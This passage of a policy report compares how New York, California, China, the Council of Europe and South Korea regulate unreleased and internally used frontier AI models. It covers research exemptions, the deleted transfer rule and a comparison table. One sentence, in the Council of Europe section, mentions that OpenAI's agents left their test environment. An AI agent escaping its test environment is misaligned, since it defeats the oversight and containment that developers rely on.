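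Legislators did not define academic research, but they narrowed the group that can claim the exemption for it. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill exempted accredited universities regardless of location. Under the current text, a Boston university that runs a frontier model on computers in New York has no exemption. State universities may not need an exemption, because the Act applies to a "person", which it defines as companies, individuals and other "nongovernmental" bodies.

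A separate clause exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share a state-backed computing centre, regardless of the kind of work the consortium does.

Academic opposition continued after the concession to universities. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill.

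#### What happened to the rule on transfers

Under the earlier print, a developer that transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model also passed on its duties, and the new owner became the "large developer". According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the bill that went to the governor still contained this rule, but the 2026 amendment deleted it. The remaining rule on transfers, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, requires the disclosure statement to be renewed "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

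Suppose a drug company that has never trained a frontier model gives a private university in New York the money and chips to train one with 2 × 10^26 operations, in return for the option to buy the model afterwards.

If the company's own engineers run the training, the company has trained the model and the university's exemption does not cover the company. If the company doesn't run the training but pays for it and dictates the design and the date, the state could argue that the company "initiated" it. If the professors decide how to build the model and publish what they learn, the university is probably the only developer, and it is exempt. The exemption does not mention funding, so the source of the money makes no difference. Preparing the model for the company's own business would be harder to call academic research.

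The company then buys the model and gives it to its staff. The deleted rule would have made it the responsible developer. Under the current definitions, it seems to owe no framework, incident reports or summaries on internal use, because it has trained nothing. The state might argue that any further training by the company makes the original run count too. The same doubt arises over fine-tuning in California.

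The gap is narrow and mainly helps rich companies in other industries. OpenAI or Google would gain little from buying a university's model, because each is already a large frontier developer whose framework must cover its frontier models, presumably including those it buys. The deleted rule was also easy to avoid, since it would not have applied if the university kept any rights in the model, such as the right to use it for teaching. The Department of Financial Services, which administers the Act, can add reporting duties by regulation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes, but it could hardly use that power to regulate companies that do not meet the Act's definitions.

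### China: duties that begin with public service

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", in the Emerging Technology Observatory's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

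The April 2023 draft of China's Interim Measures applied to anyone who develops and uses generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the regulators removed the word "develops" and added the express exception. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the final text as excluding both research and internal applications.

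The Measures apply when a company offers a model to the mainland public, whatever its purpose in developing it. A Chinese bank that uses its own language model only for internal tasks is exempt indefinitely, without having to claim that it is doing research. So is a developer that serves only customers abroad. Once a company opens its model to the mainland public, the Measures also cover how it trained the model, including whether its data came from lawful sources, much as the EU's duties do.

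The Measures do not define "public". *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023) predicts that regulators will decide case by case, and warns that a broad reading could blur the exception. An app that anyone with a phone can use is clearly public, but it is less clear whether a model is public when a company supplies it to 50 hospitals whose doctors use it on patients.

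#### Other Chinese rules for unreleased models

A developer not covered by the Interim Measures must still obey other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to personal data in its training set. That law has no general research exemption like the GDPR's research privileges.

China also has national rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, which cover companies as well as universities. An organisation working in AI must set up a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Projects that need a second review by outside experts include work on models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, and on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

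As in medicine, calling the work research therefore adds a duty, though it is less clear how much it adds for a frontier model. A company that does not release its language model could argue that the model cannot influence the public because the public never sees it. A reviewer could answer that the rule concerns what the model can do. The company's own committee also conducts the first review, and it may be reluctant to stop an expensive project.

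### The Council of Europe: a test of possible harm

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify the convention must apply it to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but can choose how.

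Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not apply if testing or similar activities have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Even for exempt research, the convention encourages states to set up supervised test environments and asks them to share information about risks that have arisen in research.

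This approach follows the argument from risk more closely than a test based only on the stage of development. If psychologists try an emotion-reading camera on pupils for a term, the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research might protect them even from an outright ban. The convention's exemption would not apply, whatever the psychologists' purpose, because recording children's faces has the potential to interfere with the children's privacy.

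The weakness is that someone has to recognise the potential for harm before the test starts, and the developer usually makes that judgement. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave their test environment. A state could solve this by requiring developers to record their reasons, or by listing tests that always count as risky, but the convention leaves this to each state.

It is also unclear whether a model that only employees use has been "made available for use". The ordinary meaning of the words seems to cover use by employees. If so, research on an unreleased model would lose the exemption once employees start using it, and the state would have to address the risks even if no test went wrong.

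### One internal model under five sets of rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties for the largest models at the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. These duties fall on AI businesses, and the Act defines an AI developer as a business that both develops AI and provides it to others. Training a model without providing it to others therefore probably doesn't trigger them.

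Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own AI research.

| Rules | Event that triggers the duties | Result for this company |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Start of a training run above 10^26 operations | Covered: framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Covered, and must also register |
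| China, Interim Measures | Service to the mainland public | Not covered; ethics review and data protection law may apply |
| Council of Europe convention | Making a system available for use, or risky testing | Depends on whether staff use counts, and on national law |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providing a model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Probably not covered |

The company gains nothing in California or New York by describing the work as science, because its reason for training a model doesn't affect its duties under either state's law. In China, it doesn't need to describe the work that way. Only the EU makes a company's scientific purpose decisive, and the first dispute there would be whether internal use triggers the duties for models.

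Location matters more than purpose in the United States. A company could avoid New York's RAISE Act by keeping the model's training, computers and users out of the state. Letting a few employees in Manhattan use the model would probably bring it under the Act, because it would then operate in New York "in part". California's SB 53 has no such geographic limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the constitutional doctrine that restricts states from regulating commerce outside their borders. A company that trains in Texas and has no staff in California could raise that doctrine against SB 53.

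If the company had investors' money but only $20 million in revenue, it would still be a frontier developer in both California and New York, but it would not have to produce a framework or summaries. If it were a private university in New York, that state's Act would not apply to its academic research, but a Californian university with a budget above $500 million might have all the duties of a large company.

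If the company sells a small model that it distilled from the large one, both could fall outside the EU's rules on systemic risk. California still covers the large model because the company trained it. The small one is not a frontier model if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the company need not publish a transparency report about the product customers use. New York's original Act covered such distilled models, but the final version does not, as MultiState notes.

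Federal law could remove the duties that American states impose. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Davis Wright Tremaine writes that President Trump's executive order on AI suggests several ways to attack state laws like New York's. If one succeeded, an American company that used a frontier model only internally could lose its only duty to tell a state government about the risks of that use.
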